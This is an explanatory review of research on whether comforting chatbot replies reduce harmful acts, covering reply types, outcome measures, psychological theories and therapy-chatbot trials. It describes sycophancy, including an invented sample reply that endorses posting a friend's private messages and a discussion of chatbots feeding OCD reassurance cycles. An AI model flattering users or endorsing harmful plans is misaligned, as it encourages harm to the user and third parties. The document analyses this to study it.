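# Emotional support from AI chatbots and whether soothing responses change harmful behaviour

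## What chatbots do when they comfort people, and what would count as changed behaviour

AI chatbots are programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. People use them for work, study and comfort. Someone who feels lonely, frightened or humiliated can describe the situation at any hour and get a warm, fluent answer within seconds. Many people who do this report feeling better afterwards.

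Feeling calmer and acting less harmfully are different outcomes, and researchers have measured feelings far more often than acts. Harmful behaviour means an act that endangers or damages the person or someone else, such as self-harm, a threat, or a message sent to wreck a friendship. People often do things they regret when they are upset, so a chatbot that calms someone might also make such acts less likely. Spichak (2026), in *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?*, reported that many people use these models for mental health support even though data on safety, long-term outcomes and effectiveness are lacking.

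### What a comforting reply is made of

A supportive reply can soothe, reframe and endorse at the same time. Soothing comforts the person by describing their feelings as understandable, calming them or affirming their worth. Reframing offers another way to see the situation, sometimes by gently disagreeing. Endorsement agrees with the person's account of events, their moral judgement or their plan. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction in *What Users Cannot See* and found that how much a reply soothes is almost unrelated to how much it endorses, though soothing and reframing tend to occur together.

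Suppose a user writes that a friend mocked them in front of a whole party, that they feel sick about it, and that tonight they are going to post two years of the friend's private messages. A chatbot could soothe and do nothing else:

> That sounds horrible, and it makes sense that you feel sick about it. One bad evening doesn't change who you are. You can take a few quiet minutes, since nobody needs anything from you right now.

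This reply doesn't mention the friend's motives or the messages. A user set on posting the messages might take that silence as permission, or might cool down and lose interest. We can't tell which from the wording alone.

A reply that soothes and reframes could be just as warm:

> That sounds horrible, and it makes sense that you feel sick about it. One bad evening doesn't change who you are. I wonder if she was performing for the others and didn't see your face. What would you most want her to understand?

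And so could a reply that soothes and endorses:

> That sounds horrible, and it makes sense that you feel sick about it. One bad evening doesn't change who you are. She set out to humiliate you, and people should know what she's like, so you should post them.

In the last three statements, the chatbot agrees with the user about different things. "She set out to humiliate you" states a guess about the friend's motive as fact. "People ought to know" endorses the user's judgement of the friend, and "Post them" endorses the plan. Only the last endorses an action, but the other two give reasons for it, so a reply without "Post them" could still encourage the user to post.

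Endorsement is sometimes appropriate. The friend may really have been cruel, and a person who has been wronged can reasonably want someone to acknowledge it. But the chatbot has heard only one side of the quarrel, which usually gives it little basis for agreeing. A chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts warrant is called sycophancy.

Correction means telling a person that a belief is mistaken or that a planned act would do harm, as in "Posting those messages would hurt her, and probably the other people she mentions in them." It is more direct than even firm reframing because it states the conclusion, whereas the reframing reply above leaves the user to work out what to do. A chatbot can still soothe the user while correcting them.

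Reassurance means telling a worried person that things are fine or that they did nothing wrong. It sounds like soothing, but it makes a claim about the world. "Everyone will have forgotten by Monday" may be false, while "It makes sense that you feel sick" is safe to say whatever happened at the party. Suppose the user posts the messages, starts to feel guilty, and asks whether that was wrong. Answering "You did nothing wrong" would comfort them but also approve the act.

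### From liking a reply to acting differently

Researchers who study chatbots and distress measure different things, which can be ranked from the user's opinion of the reply at the bottom to the user's behaviour at the top.

| Outcome | What a researcher would record about the user in the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A rating of the reply as helpful or kind | People can like a reply that keeps them angry |
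| Mood | How upset the user feels just after the chat | The relief may be gone by morning |
| Symptoms | A score on a depression or anxiety questionnaire covering recent weeks | A person with few symptoms can still plan revenge |
| Behavioural intention | How likely the user thinks they are to post the messages | Plans change once the friend rings up, or fails to |
| Self-reported act | The user's answer, a week later, about whether they posted them | People forget, and they leave out what shames them |
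| Observed act | The post itself, or its absence | Some acts leave no trace, such as passing a phone around a table |

Suicidal ideation, which means thoughts of being dead or of killing oneself, is a symptom, while a suicide attempt is a behaviour. A reduction in ideation is valuable, but it doesn't show whether people made fewer attempts.

Evidence of one kind of change does not establish the next, because other factors can intervene. If a study finds that people who used a chatbot ended up with lower depression scores, concluding that they also harmed themselves less requires assuming that depression was driving the harm, that the improvement was large enough to matter at the moment of acting, and that nothing in the conversations pushed the other way. Each assumption may be true, but the depression scores do not test any of them.

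Satisfaction and mood can also be misleading measures of whether a reply changed behaviour. The user who reads "Post them" may rate the chatbot highly, feel calmer, and post the messages. A user who gets the correction may close the app in irritation and give it a low rating, but never post them. In that case, ranking the two replies by satisfaction and mood would give the opposite order from ranking them by whether the messages were posted.

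Many studies measure mood rather than harmful behaviour for a practical reason. Every participant has a mood, so researchers can measure it in all of them within minutes, but serious harmful acts are rare. If one participant in 200 would commit such an act during a study, researchers comparing 200 people who use the chatbot with 200 who don't should expect about one act in each group. Even if the chatbot halved the rate, a study of that size would be too small to detect the change. Milder acts, such as sending an angry message or apologising, happen more often and are easier to count, but researchers have to follow people after the conversation ends to record them.

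### Which chatbots, and how many people

The word "chatbot" covers systems with different purposes. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handle nearly any request. Companion chatbots such as Replika present a lasting character who acts as a friend or partner. Purpose-built therapy chatbots deliver techniques from psychotherapy or counselling, usually within set limits. Woebot, an early one, delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. Ebb, from the meditation company Headspace, is more recent. According to *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (2026), clinical psychologists and researchers built it around motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change, and intended it for people whose difficulties fall short of a clinical disorder.

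Therapy chatbots and general assistants are not always easy to tell apart. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* that some chatbots may already deliver what counts as therapy while denying it to avoid regulators' attention. The type of system still matters when reading evidence, because a good result for a chatbot with a fixed programme of exercises and an emergency procedure does not apply to a general assistant that has neither.

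Most people who use chatbots for emotional support use general assistants. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Leiden University, surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries in November 2025. Overall, 28.9% had used a chatbot for emotional support, with shares of about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands and 59% in the United Kingdom. Of those users, about 80% named ChatGPT. Nearly half wanted help with stress or anxiety and 30% wanted support with a relationship, so a message about a quarrel with a friend is not unusual.

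Dorit Hadar Shoval, a psychologist at Tel-Hai College in Israel, and colleagues found almost the same percentage in the same month. They surveyed 584 Israeli adults, and 29.3% had at least once asked a chatbot for emotional support, advice on coping or help with their mental health, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis in emotional distress are turning to ChatGPT for help, study finds*. The match is partly coincidence, because the Israeli survey included only people who already used AI, while the Leiden survey also included people who did not.

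Among the Israelis in severe distress the figure rose to 47%, or about 31 of 66 people. In a group that small, chance alone could have moved the figure by about 12 percentage points either way. NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (2026), a Russian-language report on the same survey, states that it counted everything from a single chat to regular use and did not assess whether the chats helped or harmed. The survey therefore could not have shown that AI deepens the isolation it is meant to relieve, a possibility the newspaper's article raises in its opening.

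Bodner and colleagues collected surveys from 2024 to 2026 and estimated that about 27% of AI users turn to it for mental health support, but published figures range from 3% to 70%, so figures near 30% are uncertain. Some researchers asked about "therapy" and others about "companionship" or "wellness", and many didn't define the term. The average was 19% in polls that verified who was answering and 35.8% in the rest.

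Online samples also attract people who like technology. In *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, a survey of US adults, 24% of participants used general-purpose models for their mental health. After a deliberately cautious adjustment for the surplus of technology adopters, the researchers estimated that 13 to 17 million adults do so nationally, or about 5 or 6% of the adult population.

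### How to read a trial

Surveys of this kind can show that distressed people use chatbots more, but not why. Distress may lead people to use chatbots, using chatbots may add to their distress, or something else, such as living alone, may cause both.

A randomised controlled trial is designed to avoid this problem. Researchers randomly assign people either to use the chatbot or to join a control group. With enough participants, random assignment spreads lonely people, severely depressed people and keen technology users about evenly across both groups. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the difference most likely comes from what the researchers gave them.

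The meaning of that difference depends on what the control group got. If its members were on a waiting list and got nothing until the study ended, a trial can show that the chatbot was better than nothing, but the benefit might come from the exercises, the attention or the expectation of getting better. Researchers would need a control group whose chatbot gave the same replies without the soothing to find out what the soothing does. Testing the effect of endorsement would mean keeping the warmth constant and varying only the agreement, as in the replies about the party.

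Trials often report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around the average. If scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the chatbot group finishes 3 points lower on average than the control group, then *d* is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69% of the chatbot group did better than the average member of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

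Effect sizes of this kind suit scores. For outcomes that either happen or do not, such as posting the messages, researchers often use an odds ratio. The odds of an act are the number of people who did it divided by the number who did not. Suppose 20 of 100 people who got the endorsing reply posted the messages, and 10 of 100 who got the purely soothing reply did. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the first group and 10 to 90, or about 0.11, in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

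In this invented case, the share of people who posted doubled, from 10% to 20%, so the odds ratio of 2.25 does not mean that people were 2.25 times as likely to post. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two shares when an act is rare, but the gap grows as the act becomes more common. For rare acts, it is more useful to know how many people are involved. A rise from one person in 1,000 to two also gives an odds ratio of about 2, but it means one extra person in every thousand.

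## Theory: why relief might reduce harmful behaviour, leave it alone or increase it

Whether relief makes a harmful act less likely depends on why the person would have done it. Someone who hurts themselves to end an unbearable feeling has less reason to do so once the feeling passes. Someone who asks the same frightened question forty times a day gets relief from each answer, and that relief helps to keep them asking. Comfort would not change acts that have little to do with how upset a person is. Psychologists developed these ideas by studying people with their friends, relatives and therapists, so they are still mostly predictions when applied to chatbots.

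### When distress drives the act

Many people who injure themselves without wanting to die say they do it to feel better. Chapman, Gratz and Brown (2006) built their experiential avoidance model around this in *Solving the puzzle of deliberate self-harm*. In this model, something sets off an emotion that the person finds intolerable. They injure themselves, the emotion eases for a while, and the relief makes them more likely to do the same next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it takes something unpleasant away.

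People's own explanations fit the model. In a review of 46 studies with more than 10,000 participants, summarised by Leeds Beckett University, between 63% and 78% of people who self-injured said they did it to ease distress in the short term. But people can misremember why they did something, so some researchers prompt participants several times a day to report their mood and any self-injury. Brown, Dhingra and colleagues (2022) reviewed 19 such studies in *A systematic review of the relationship between momentary emotional states* and found that bad feelings typically rise before self-injury and fall afterwards.

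Many of those studies were small, and one with more frequent reports contradicts the second half of the pattern. *High-frequency ecological momentary assessment of emotional and interpersonal states* used hourly reports from 73 adolescent girls, covering 52 acts of self-injury. The girls tended to injure themselves when they felt worse than usual, as the model predicts. But they felt even worse in the hour afterwards, so if self-injury brought any relief, it lasted less than an hour.

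The first half matters more for chatbots, because if self-injury follows spikes in distress, a reply that reduces that distress should remove part of the motive, provided it arrives in time. But the diary studies can't show whether the distress causes the self-injury, since something else, such as an argument with a parent, might cause both.

Brown and colleagues mention motives other than relief from distress, including self-punishment and communicating a need. Calming someone may do little to change a belief that they deserve to be punished, though affirming their worth might change it. And someone who wants another person to notice won't get that from a private chat.

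### When relief rewards the habit

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, frightening thoughts and feel driven to neutralise them through acts such as asking for reassurance.

1. He thinks he may have hit a cyclist, and takes the thought as a sign of real danger for which he would be to blame.
2. He asks his wife whether he could have hit someone without noticing.
3. She says no. The danger seems smaller, some of the responsibility for judging it is now hers, and his anxiety drops.
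4. The drop rewards the asking, so he is more likely to ask the next time he has a doubt.
5. He never finds out what would have happened if he hadn't asked. The fear keeps its force and soon returns with an objection, such as that his wife wasn't in the car.

According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, reassurance lowers both the perceived threat and the person's sense of responsibility, but the relief is temporary and the person never gets to see that the feared outcome does not happen. The reassurance seeking itself then increases, and the person gives up more to make time for it.

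In health anxiety the trigger is often a bodily sensation, such as a headache that the person fears is caused by a tumour. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* compared patients with the two conditions. Everyone in both groups said they sought reassurance when they had interpreted thoughts, images or sensations as bad signs, and that doing so was hard to resist and took up time. Patients with health anxiety were much less likely than those with OCD to say they also sought support, meaning help with bearing the feeling instead of an answer to the doubt.

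The main psychological treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, works against the cycle. The driver would take the same road home without going back to look or asking anyone for reassurance. Therapists once explained the benefit mainly as fear wearing off with practice. Many now think the patient learns that the disaster he predicted didn't happen, and that this new knowledge competes with the old fear. To learn this, he has to stay uncertain long enough to see that his prediction was wrong, and reassurance ends the uncertainty too early.

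Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) apply this to chatbots in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*. A wife gets tired of the question, or a therapist teaches her to stop answering it, but a chatbot answers in seconds at any hour, sounds sure, and will rephrase the answer until it fits the doubt exactly. Zaboski and colleagues call the delay, discomfort and uncertainty that a chatbot removes "therapeutic friction". They also describe the opposite failure, in which a sycophantic chatbot may accept the frightening premise and list ways a driver could hit someone without noticing, confirming the fear that treatment is meant to test.

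Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* similarly says that chatbots could plausibly feed the cycle of searching and worrying about symptoms in health anxiety, but that nobody has established that they do.

At least one case looks like what the theory predicts. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She asked ChatGPT whether her emails sounded aggressive, what a boyfriend's messages meant, and later whether they would get back together. She told it not to sugarcoat its answers, then asked whether it was "just saying that". The answers made her more confident at first, but over two years she came to trust her own judgement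 less. She kept asking for predictions about her graduate school applications even though they increased her distress. This is one patient's account, without standardised measurements, and she already doubted herself before she used ChatGPT, so the case can't show that the chatbot caused the decline.

The theory counts against reassurance much more than against soothing. A chatbot could answer the driver warmly without settling the question:

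> Not knowing is frightening, and I can see how badly you want an answer. If I gave you one, the doubt would probably come back within the hour. What were you going to do this evening before the doubt started?

Even this could become a ritual if he came back for it every twenty minutes. Zaboski and colleagues suggest looking at how a person knows when to stop. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan an exposure exercise stops when the plan is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when it feels right.

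### Going over it again, and letting it out

People also use conversation to co-ruminate, which means repeatedly discussing a problem, speculating about it and dwelling on the bad feelings. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* describes earlier research as fairly consistent in finding that people experience co-rumination as good for the relationship, but that it can increase negative emotions. A person may therefore feel closer to someone without feeling relieved.

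Talking about problems with friends can bring validation, advice and help with coping, as *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks* points out. It seems to become harmful when friends go over the same problems again and again without getting anywhere, which is known as co-rumination. According to *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*, bad feelings rise during these conversations particularly when neither friend tries to find a distraction or solve the problem. The harm varies, and co-rumination may even help some young people. In *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, socially anxious young adolescents who co-ruminated showed a weaker link between their anxiety and depression, perhaps because the benefit of having a close friend to talk to outweighed the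 harm of dwelling on problems.

The user whose friend mocked them at a party might describe it to a chatbot five nights in a row, and each time the chatbot might name the hurt and ask for more detail. The user may find these conversations intimate and rate them highly while the insult hurts as much as it did at first. A human friend would probably have changed the subject by the third night. The talks would also have brought the two friends closer, which seems to be the beneficial part of co-rumination.

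Venting rests on a different idea, that anger builds up and people need to release it. In *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants to compare activities that lower physical arousal with activities that raise it. They reported effects as Hedges' *g*, which is read like *d* but corrects for small samples. Negative values mean less anger or aggression. Calming activities such as deep breathing and meditation had an average effect of −0.63, with a plausible range from −0.82 to −0.43. Activities that raised arousal, such as jogging or hitting a punchbag, had an average effect close to zero (−0.02).

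The figure for aggression alone was even larger, at −0.74. Much of that evidence comes from questionnaires in which people describe their own aggressiveness, so it doesn't directly show that calming people changes what they do. In studies that relied on reports from others, such as parents or teachers, the pooled effect of calming activities was only −0.10, and chance could explain it. The effect was also weak, at −0.22, among people whom the researchers had provoked, for instance by insulting an essay they had written, and its plausible range just touched zero. Kjærvik and Bushman write that calming worked even after provocation, which is a stronger claim than their figure supports. Someone typing to a chatbot right after being humiliated is more like the provoked participants than the others.

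None of the arousal-increasing activities listed in the review is a conversation with a sympathetic listener, so the review doesn't show that complaining to a chatbot fails. But it gives a reason to distinguish soothing from reframing. Kjærvik and Bushman used a theory in which an emotion consists of bodily arousal and the person's interpretation of it. Soothing reduces the arousal, while reframing changes the interpretation. Endorsement also affects the interpretation, but in the opposite direction. If a chatbot says "She set out to humiliate you", it gives the user a stronger reason to be angry, however gently it says so. In the pooled studies, calming activities that also worked on people's thinking had about twice the effect of those that didn't (−0.73 against −0.34). The activities with the larger effect were programmes such as cognitive therapy combined with mindfulness, so they are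 better evidence for the general idea than for the effect of any particular sentence a chatbot might write.

### From "I won't" to not doing it

A user who has calmed down may tell the chatbot that they have decided not to post the messages, but a change in intention may not produce an equal change in behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments in which researchers successfully changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. A change in intention of *d* = 0.66 led to a change in behaviour of *d* = 0.36, a little over half as large.

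*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reviews why people often fail to do what they intend. It reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in what people do. People forget, miss the moment or have second thoughts, and habits can trigger an act before intentions have any effect. People who plan while calm also tend to overlook how they will feel when they are hungry, frightened or furious. In some experiments, bad moods and high arousal led people to take risks they hadn't intended to take. Someone who decides during a chat not to post something harmful may therefore still post it later that night, after seeing a new photo that upsets them.

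The gap between intention and action also means that some users who announce a harmful plan would have dropped it without any help, since Sheeran and Webb found that the gap comes mainly from people who intend to act and then don't. It is hard to say how many, because the examples in their review are mostly acts people consider desirable, such as exercising or saving energy. Revenge may be easier to carry out than a fitness programme, since posting old messages takes a few seconds.

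### Why motivational interviewing needs both halves

Counsellors who want to change behaviour have long had to deal with clients who half want to change. Motivational interviewing, the style behind the Headspace chatbot Ebb, combines empathy with attention to conflict between what a person is doing and what they care about. The counsellor listens and reflects back what the client has said before raising the conflict. Applied to the party, a reply might run:

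> That sounds horrible, and it makes sense that you feel sick about it. You said earlier that you don't want to lose the rest of the group. How would posting the messages fit with that?

Empathy alone may not change a person's plan, but pointing out the conflict without empathy can feel like an accusation. People who are unsure about their plan often respond by defending it, which gives them practice in arguing for it.

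Sheeran and Webb's review offers some support for this reasoning, although it isn't about motivational interviewing. Tracking progress helps people reach their goals, perhaps because it shows them how far they still have to go. Yet people often avoid checking their progress, apparently to protect their good opinion of themselves. A warm reply might make checking feel less threatening. Sheeran and Webb also report that intentions predict behaviour better when they come from a person's own beliefs about the consequences rather than other people's pressure. This is a reason to ask the user about the group instead of lecturing them about privacy.

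### Two paths from a reply to an act

A reply can affect an act by changing how distressed the person is, and it can affect the act directly, by encouraging or discouraging it. A small model puts the two together:

> total effect = (effect of the reply on distress × effect of distress on the act) + direct effect of the reply on the act

In an example with invented numbers, a reply lowers the user's distress by 1 point on a ten-point scale. Each extra point of distress adds 2 percentage points to the chance that the user posts the messages, so the relief lowers that chance by 2 percentage points. But the reply also endorses the plan, which raises the chance by 3. The net change is (−1 × 2) + 3 = +1 percentage point, so a 10% chance of posting rises to 11% despite the lower distress.

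With these numbers, the reply would have to lower distress by 1.5 points just to offset the effect of the endorsement. Under other invented values, the same amount of relief can go with less harm, no change or more harm.

| Invented case | Change in distress | Effect of each point of distress on the risk | Direct effect | Total change in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothes and endorses the plan | −1 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
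| Soothes only | −1 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Soothes and raises a conflict with the user's goals | −1 | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Soothes, but distress isn't driving the act | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soothes guilt that was holding the user back | −1 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

Relief might increase harmful behaviour because some bad feelings restrain people. A user who feels guilty about what they are planning may be less likely to do it, and a chatbot that relieves the guilt would remove that restraint, even without endorsing the plan.

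Reassurance complicates the model because its effect on distress depends on when a researcher measures it. Compared with getting no answer, the driver's anxiety might be 2 points lower a minute after the answer and half a point higher a month later. A researcher who measured it only after a minute would conclude that the replies were working.

Research on suicide prevention suggests that the direct path can matter a great deal. *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations* covers four controlled studies of 3,412 emergency department patients. The interventions helped patients understand the crisis and plan how to stay safe, and staff contacted them afterwards. Both studies that counted suicide attempts found fewer of them, and in one the risk was 83% lower over two years. Neither of the two studies that measured suicidal ideation found a reduction. Four studies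 are few, but their results fit the idea that people can act more safely while still feeling terrible. A chatbot that helped a user call someone might have a similar effect.

An experiment that randomly assigns replies can measure their total effect on behaviour and their effect on distress. It is harder to separate the effect that works through distress from the direct effect, because distress itself is not randomly assigned. The participants who calm down most may have had milder quarrels and would have behaved better anyway. Clinical trials of therapy chatbots mostly measure the change in distress, while experiments that compare agreeing with challenging chatbots provide more evidence about the direct effect.

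### Predictions that a study could check

The theories are specific enough to be wrong, and each one points to something a researcher could record about chatbot users.

| Idea | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-injury as escape | When a chat lowers distress during a bad hour, self-injury in the next few hours becomes less likely | Distress falls and self-injury stays as frequent |
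| Reassurance cycle | Certain, instant, repeatable answers bring relief at once, then more asking and more anxiety over weeks | People who get such answers ask less as time goes on |
| Co-rumination | Repeated chats about one problem feel close but worsen mood, unless they turn to solutions or distraction | Mood improves just as much without any such turn |
| Calming anger | Soothing with reframing reduces angry acts more than soothing alone | Adding reframing makes no difference |
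| Intention-behaviour gap | Replies change what users say they will do more than what they do | Acts change as much as stated plans |
| Motivational interviewing | Warmth combined with a question about the user's goals changes acts more than either does alone | Warmth alone works as well |
| Two paths | Of two equally soothing replies, the one that endorses the plan leads to more harmful acts | Both lead to the same number |

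A fair test of the reassurance cycle would have to separate the properties of an answer, such as its speed and certainty, from its source. Zaboski and colleagues propose varying the properties while keeping the source the same. If instant, certain answers interfere with learning as much when they come from a person as when they come from a chatbot, the effect depends on the kind of answer. Zaboski and colleagues also expect that why patients use a chatbot will predict how their treatment goes better than how much they use it. They accept that their case is weaker if frequency is the better predictor.

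Researchers would also need to know what kinds of people were in their study. Quick, certain comfort might help one person get safely through a dangerous hour but give another a reason to ask for more reassurance. A study that combined such people could find an average effect near zero even if the replies had helped some and harmed others.

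## Clinical trials of therapy chatbots: symptoms and behaviour

Most randomised trials of therapy chatbots measure how people feel, usually with two questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about depression and is scored out of 27, and the GAD-7 has seven questions about anxiety and is scored out of 21. Both ask how often the person has had each problem over the past two weeks. One PHQ-9 question covers thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, but neither questionnaire asks whether the person has hurt themselves or anyone else.

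### Therabot against a waiting list

Therabot is a generative chatbot, so it composes new replies instead of choosing from prewritten ones. Its developers at Dartmouth College trained it on dialogues between therapists and patients based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In 2025, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot. They used social media adverts to recruit 210 American adults who had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks and stayed available without prompts for another four.

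Symptoms fell more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list in all three groups, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports average falls of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about body image and weight. These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they overstate Therabot's effect if some users would have improved anyway. People tend to join a trial when they feel unusually bad, and many then return towards their normal state. Comparing users with the waiting list accounts for this improvement.

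The eating result is about people's concerns rather than their behaviour, and someone may worry less about their weight but still skip meals. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) described the result as a reduction in symptoms of disordered eating, which a reader could easily take to mean fewer binges or skipped meals.

Staff also watched over the users, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and correcting Therabot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. When the software detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a clinical team, and its results may not hold for an unsupervised chatbot.

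Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compared the benefits to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. But the trial tested Therabot only against a waiting list, so his comparison relies on other studies with different patients.

### Tougher comparisons: a workbook and ChatGPT

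In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with a digital workbook, a harder test than comparing it with a waiting list. They recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores. For six weeks, 322 of them had access to Limbic Care, a generative AI app that delivers CBT through conversation, and 218 had access to the workbook, which contained the same lessons and exercises. The researchers paid participants for filling in surveys but not for using the materials.

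People opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes on it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the workbook. But their symptoms didn't improve more with the app. Depression scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.46 and 3.13 points, a difference that chance could explain. A further analysis found that the data were about six times as likely if the two worked equally well as if they didn't.

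About 83% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the result. Adverse events, which included infections, anxiety and family conflicts, affected 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users, and none counted as serious. The researchers included staff of Limbic, the company that makes the app, and they had predicted that it would reduce symptoms more. The result deserves some extra trust because it went against their prediction and the company's interest.

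The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either the app or the workbook helped. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both helped, because scores fell further than they usually do for people on waiting lists and because people who spent longer on the materials improved faster. The second argument is weak, since people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep up with exercises.

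In the survey at the end of the trial, both groups rated themselves more likely than before to try therapy with a human, and the app made no difference. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that chatbots discourage people from seeing therapists, but the survey measured only intentions, and the trial ended too early to measure whether participants went to therapy.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with an ordinary one. In their three-week trial, 44 people used ChatMind, which steers each conversation towards a small step the user could take. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires. Depression on the PHQ-9 fell more in both chatbot groups than in the questionnaire group, with a *d* of −0.47 for ChatMind and −0.44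 for ChatGPT. (Minus signs here mean fewer symptoms.)

These effects are close to medium in size, but they amount to about 2.7 and 2.5 points on the questionnaire, less than the roughly 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest change that matters to patients. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on measures of anxiety and well-being or on a second depression questionnaire, which also asks how much depression interferes with daily life.

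ChatMind and ChatGPT had nearly equal results on the PHQ-9, with a difference in *d* of 0.03. The trial was too small to show that they work equally well, because a moderate advantage for either chatbot remains plausible. Only 39% of the ChatMind group and 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine sessions, and 92 of the 147 participants answered the final questionnaire. Kuta and colleagues recorded no adverse events, though they had excluded anyone being treated for a psychiatric condition.

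The two trials' results are broadly consistent. Chatbots did better than no treatment on at least one measure of depression, but a workbook did as well as a chatbot, and a general assistant did about as well as a purpose-built one. The benefit may come from something all of these share, such as spending time on a problem or expecting to improve.

### Whether the comforting part helps

No trial described so far varied how soothing the chatbot was while keeping everything else the same, but data from Limbic Care bear on the question. The app includes an open chat that offers empathetic listening, and separate guided sessions that explore a problem and lead to a CBT exercise. App users who completed more guided sessions saw their anxiety fall faster. Those who sent more messages in the open chat did not improve significantly faster on any measure. We would expect this if soothing has to be combined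 with work on the problem to help. But users chose their own features, and those who chose guided sessions may have been more ready to change.

By contrast, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support reduced symptoms more than chatbots built around tasks. The paper is a meta-analysis, which averages results across trials, and it covers 14 trials of generative chatbots with 6,314 participants. The overall effect was 0.30 in favour of chatbots, with a plausible range from 0.004 (almost nothing) to 0.59.

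The trials' results varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any single chatbot. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.85 in the harmful direction to 1.67 in the helpful one. The 14 trials covered such different chatbots and users that the advantage of the sociable chatbots could easily come from something other than their warmth.

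A chatbot that understands users better isn't necessarily better liked. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) gave 160 adults either a generative version of Woebot or the older version with prewritten replies. Over two weeks, the generative version described users' problems to their satisfaction 98% of the time, against 69% for the older one. Users rated their satisfaction and their bond with the chatbot almost the same in both groups. The researchers, who worked for Woebot's maker, didn't measure symptoms, so the trial can't show whether the more accurate empathy relieved anyone's distress.

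### Distress and health behaviours in the pooled trials

Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, come closest to comparing chatbots' effects on feelings with their effects on behaviour. They reviewed 31 randomised trials in adolescents and young adults, with 29,637 participants, and calculated one average effect for distress and another for health behaviours. Both are standardised mean differences, which can be read like *d*.

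| Outcome | Trials | Average effect | Plausible range | Chatbot users who did better than the average control participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress (lower is better) | 21 | −0.35 | −0.46 to −0.24 | about 64% |
| Health behaviours (higher is better) | 6 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 | about 54% |

On these figures, chatbots change behaviour about a third as much as they change feelings. This gap is consistent with the idea that feeling better only partly leads people to act differently, but the behaviour figure is too weak to support a firm conclusion.

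The main problem with the pooled average is that it combines very different outcomes. The six trials supplied nine, covering not smoking, managing stress, mindfulness, coping with pain, and "safety behaviours" around sleep, which are things people do because they are afraid of sleeping badly. Of these, only smoking clearly endangers the person who does it, and mindfulness is at least partly a state of mind. The average therefore doesn't describe the effect on any one outcome, and it doesn't measure effects on self-harm or aggression. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that combining the behaviours may hide important differences between them.

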